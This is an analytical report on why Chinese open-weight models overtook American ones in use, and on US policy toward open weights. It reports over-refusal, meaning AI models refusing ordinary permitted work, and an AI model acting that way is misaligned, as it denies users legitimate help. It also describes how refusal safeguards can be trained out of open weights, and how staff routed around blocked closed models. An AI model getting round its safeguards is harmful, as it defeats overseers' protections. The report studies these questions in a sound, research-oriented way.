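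Token share supports the reply more strongly. Five months after gpt-oss came out, Chinese models accounted for almost three-quarters of open-model tokens on OpenRouter. People may have downloaded gpt-oss and then used other models for their work. Or OpenRouter's customers may mostly want models too large to run themselves, and the gpt-oss models are small by comparison.

The clearest case of someone turning to a Chinese model because of refusals involves closed American models. In 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Safeguards on leading closed models blocked staff from analysing the captured attack code, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Staff completed the analysis with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, running it on their own servers. Stan (2026) adds in *Hugging Face CEO* that the intruder had used American models.

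This was legitimate security work, and American companies lost the job because of the refusals. The case fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits when nothing in the request sounded malicious. But it doesn't show whether an American open-weight model would have done as well.

### The reasons developers give

Surveys don't show whether developers choose Chinese models because Western ones refuse too much. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked 1,411 developers about the challenges of using open models. The most common answers were infrastructure or computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%), and 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Refusals were not among the listed challenges, and the results cover open models as a whole, so the survey could not identify developers who had left a particular model, such as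 gpt-oss, over its refusals.

The compliance figure was 27% in North America, but it doesn't measure how many companies rule out Chinese models in particular. A firm might be just as worried about running any model without a supplier to hold responsible.

Companies mostly give cost and control as their reasons for using open models. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 龙 quotes Hugging Face's Clem Delangue as saying that technology companies don't want to hand core capabilities to a black box they can't control. The article also cites analysts at the bank UBS, who found in June 2026 that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. Many were sending simple tasks to cheaper models, including Chinese open ones, and keeping expensive models for hard tasks.

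These are reasons to leave closed models, but they don't explain why someone would choose Qwen over gpt-oss, which is also free to download and gives users as much control.

### Other explanations for the lead

Capability is one of the better explanations for why developers use Chinese open models. These models overtook American ones in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and were still ahead in January 2026. Their lead in quality was much smaller than their lead in use. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use because people tend to pick the best open model available.

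The quality of the leading Chinese models has also improved a lot. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, given the model's heavy use on OpenRouter.

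Price matters most when open models compete with closed ones. On a software engineering test called DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99 per task, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41, according to 凤凰网. But the investor Tunguz (2025) concluded from OpenRouter data that demand responds only weakly to price. Price is an even weaker explanation for the gap between Chinese and American open models, because both are free to download and gpt-oss is cheap to run for its size class. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. If price is what keeps its users, its token share should fall.

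Qwen's popularity owes a lot to its range of sizes. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Qwen accounted for 44% of those. Alibaba released eight Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, while OpenAI released its open models in two sizes. A developer using Qwen3 could start with a model that ran on a phone and move to a larger one in the same family. Willison, in *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, praised the Qwen3 launch as an example of how to release a model.

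Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai, by contrast, publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek's downloads also lean towards large models, with 47% going to those above 250 billion. Capability explains why developers use these companies' models better than range of sizes does.

Frequent releases help because interest fades quickly. Hugging Face found that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and that companies tend to lose share when they stop improving their models. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead in derivative models to its regular releases, range of sizes and Apache licence.

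Qwen and gpt-oss have the same licence, so the licence can't explain why a developer would prefer Qwen. Chinese models don't always have such simple terms. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 under its own licence, as Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* shows.

### Why Chinese companies release their weights

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give their models away. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Rai reports that it distributes Qwen through its cloud platform to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Developers also build more derivatives of Qwen, which attract more users. Open weights let a company with few customers abroad reach people who would never send their data to a server in China.

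The worldwide success of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 also helped persuade companies that had kept their models closed to release open ones. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before.

Two shocks in 2022 form the background to Chinese open-weight releases, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, leaving Chinese developers suddenly behind and short of hardware. Releasing weights eases the hardware shortage because customers and foreign hosting companies then supply the chips to run the model.

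The Chinese government promotes open-source AI through the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which supports open-source communities and encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits. In *Two Loops* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models let China put AI cheaply into factories, logistics and robots, and that these uses generate real-world data. Neither the government's support nor the industrial benefits the commission describes depend on how often the models refuse.

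### The American supply

The rise of Chinese open models coincided with the decline of Meta's. Llama was the default open model in 2024, but few developers adopted Llama 4, released in April 2025. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, and the company released few open models over the following year.

For much of that time, developers who wanted a very large open model had little choice but to use a Chinese one. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest new American model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. In the other two months, the largest were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines, with 952 billion. The largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Most American releases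 above 100 billion parameters were adapted from Chinese models.

Meta was releasing open models again by August, and on 15 October it published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The title compares the model only with American ones, and its licence limits commercial use. Meta gave it additional safety training because the weights are open, so the company evidently did not think it had to loosen its safety tuning to win developers back. Meta's smaller Muse Glimmer, which has an Apache licence, had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November, although Reflection's tests had found that a Muse Glimmer model refused ordinary requests about as often as gpt-oss-120b.

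Nvidia has been the most successful of the newer American suppliers. Its models had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, only a fifth of Qwen's total in February alone. Nemotron 3 Super started almost as strongly as gpt-oss-120b for its size, and the newer Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads by the end of November. Nvidia also has a reason to keep releasing models that has little to do with selling them, because it optimises many of them for its own chips and good models help sell the hardware.

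The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models had 14.8 million downloads over the same period. They are fully open, unlike most Chinese models. Full openness matters a great deal to researchers, but less to someone who wants the most capable coding assistant.

Reflection's Beam came out in November 2026 and Amazon's Ergo in December, too late to be included in most of these counts. Beam may eventually be a better test of whether refusals matter, because it refuses ordinary requests about as rarely as the Chinese models do. If refusals drive developers' choices, developers should switch to Beam from stricter American models of similar size and quality.

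## The value of safety tuning in open weights, and United States policy

Refusals can be trained out of an open-weight model, and a common objection is that this makes safety tuning pointless. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version of it to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without making it less capable. Most people who want such a model would not have to train it themselves, since one person can publish the modified weights. Many earlier open models already had public "uncensored" versions.

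Refusals therefore can't stop a determined attacker. They may still be worth having, depending on how much harm the model could do without them and how many people use it without modifying it.

### OpenAI's test of a modified gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking. They simulated an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches "High" biological risk if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The researchers estimated whether the model could do this from four tests of laboratory knowledge and planning.

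They compared the modified model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against the Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Spotting errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
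| Long questions about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

In hacking contests and simulated networks, the modified model did no better than o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field. Three outside reviewers (the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

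This is reassuring about gpt-oss, but less so about newer open-weight models, which are far more capable. A result from 2025 cannot show what an attacker could do with Kimi K3.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI also considered the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it would add beyond what attackers could already do with available models and tools. OpenAI gave this risk more weight than it had for earlier releases because it would have no good way to intervene after the release.

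By this standard, gpt-oss added little. In SecureBio's tests, the modified model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. But Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI judged them competitive with the modified model. The real margin may have been even smaller, because the researchers did not give the Chinese models the same dangerous training.

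The timing shows a weakness in the argument, because the two Chinese releases made OpenAI's look less risky without making anyone safer. If every company compares its model with the last release, many small steps could add up to a large increase in risk that no single company is accountable for.

### Who the refusals still affect

Critics of strict tuning say that honest users put up with the refusals while determined attackers remove them. Defenders reply that most people never modify a model, so refusals still make a customer-service chatbot safer to deploy and deter people who are curious or angry but not very persistent.

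OpenAI's test gives some support to defenders of safety tuning. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. But the uncensored versions weaken the case for tuning, since finding one takes much less effort than making one.

In either case, over-refusal is hard to justify. Refusing to identify a song or write a long story does nothing to deter a casual attacker. At least in biology, Reflection's results suggest that a company can keep the useful refusals without many of the annoying ones.

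### Filtering the training data

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data might be a sturdier safeguard. An attacker would then have to find the material and train the model on it, which takes more expertise than removing refusals.

The evidence for filtering is mixed. As part of its filtering for gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, so the reduction seems to have made little difference, though about half of the data in those datasets remained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more thoroughly, and their models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Those models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and they could still use dangerous information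 supplied in the prompt.

Filtering also has a downside for honest users. A filtered model needs to refuse less often, but it might give a vaccine researcher a confident wrong answer instead.

### Anthropic's position and the replies

These questions became a political fight in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. That month, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Critics said the companies were trying to get the government to remove their competition.

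Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry about China is that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. Open weights have little to do with that worry, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the army.

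Amodei also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models from any country may carry more of these risks than closed models, because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

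Many replies concern Anthropic's motives. The Next Web pointed out that the White House had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want Chinese models restricted. It added that this does not make the safety case wrong. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that Anthropic sells models to American government and defence customers, so its objection is to powerful AI in the wrong state's hands. The firm thought this objection might be sensible American policy but was not a safety argument. That criticism applies to Amodei's first worry but not his second, which doesn't depend on who built the model.

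Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also proposes testing instead of a ban. Every model would be tested for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and the article suggests making access to the American market conditional on passing. Such tests might reduce over-refusal. If regulators tested what models can do with their refusals removed, as OpenAI did, stricter refusals would not help a company pass.

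Another essay, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, comes closest to the developers' claim. It lists a lack of guardrails, along with coding ability, open weights and low cost, among the features of Kimi K3 that delighted technologists and alarmed security officials. "Lack" is too strong a word for ordinary chat, since Kimi K3 refused or redirected 75% of harmful requests in Reflection's tests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the concerns, saying that excellent open-source models "should be used."

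### Open weights as a contest with China

Accelerationists, such as the venture capital firm a16z, want to develop AI as fast as possible and tend to see open weights as part of a contest with China. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the United States must not let China win the AI race, and that open-source AI should spread freely.

In July 2026 a16z signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The signatories warned that premature restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems, as Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*. Nvidia's copy lists 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235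 by 2 August, including OpenAI, which had recently been warning officials about open models.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that in biology, an attacker might be able to weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

The signatories have money at stake. a16z has invested in Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both signed and both release open weights that compete with Chinese ones. It also backed Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. But the companies warning about open weights sell access to closed models, so financial interests don't settle the argument for either side.

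### The ATOM Project

Nathan Lambert shared the worry about China, but his remedy was to build better American models. He launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, in August 2025. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he wrote that at least five Chinese labs were releasing models that matched or beat the best American open model, while the United States relied on Meta. He argued that one company couldn't be expected to beat five every time.

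Lambert called for at least one American lab, and preferably several, with 10,000 or more leading chips. He thought spreading the chips over many small projects would not produce leading models. Companies, philanthropies and the government would share the cost, but he gave no total. At $2 an hour per chip, a typical price for Nvidia's H100 in 2025, renting 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year, before salaries and data.

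Lambert attributed the use of Chinese models to their performance, the number of labs making them, their range of sizes and their simpler licences. He did not blame safety tuning, and the proposal never mentions refusals. He thought that worries about backdoors, insecure code and censorship were slowing adoption in some sectors.

Some of what Lambert wanted has since happened, though it is hard to say how much the project contributed. Later in August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to open models at the Allen Institute for AI, where Lambert worked, but they must have been planning this before he published. Nvidia, Thinking Machines, Meta and Reflection have since released large open models. Lambert had asked for frontier models within 6 to 12 months, but Meta's took 14 and Reflection's 15.

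### Policy from 2024 to 2026

Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has restricted the release of open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency used marginal risk as its standard and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

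The Trump administration moved from tolerating open weights to promoting them. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, let developers decide whether to release weights, but called for leading American open models and said they had geostrategic value. It also proposed giving startups and researchers easier access to computing power.

That same year, officials privately considered restricting Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the options included:

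- putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access without a licence
- a security advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models
- an executive order making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models.

Officials who opposed regulation stopped all four. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, was an important voice on their side. He had left the White House by the time Kimi K3 came out.

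Kimi K3 revived the debate. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, but backed off after Silicon Valley objected, according to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. In August the White House settled on a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

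In November, officials were considering a milder measure that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes the measure as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions. Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives were already investigating companies' use of Chinese AI and had written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. AsiaOne attributes the models' popularity to low prices and good enough performance, and does not mention refusals.

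### The distillation dispute

The administration has taken a harder line on distillation, in which a company trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In July 2026 it accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, also called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He objected to covert copying on an industrial scale.

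That September, the security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) detailed the accusation in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said distillation was the core of these companies' model development. China dismissed the claims, ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and both American models came out after mid-2025. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although anyone can download that model under a licence that allows almost any use.

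If the accusation is broadly right, distillation helps explain how Chinese models became good enough to attract developers, but that would not show that refusals drove anyone to them.

The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Someone who gets a refusal, by contrast, knows to try another model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put the Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List over distillation.

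### Over-refusal in the policy documents

None of these policies is designed to reduce over-refusal. The Action Plan comes closest, but its measures concern political slant. It recommends that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and that CAISI test Chinese models for censorship. A model could satisfy both measures and still refuse a developer's request to write an SQL injection test.
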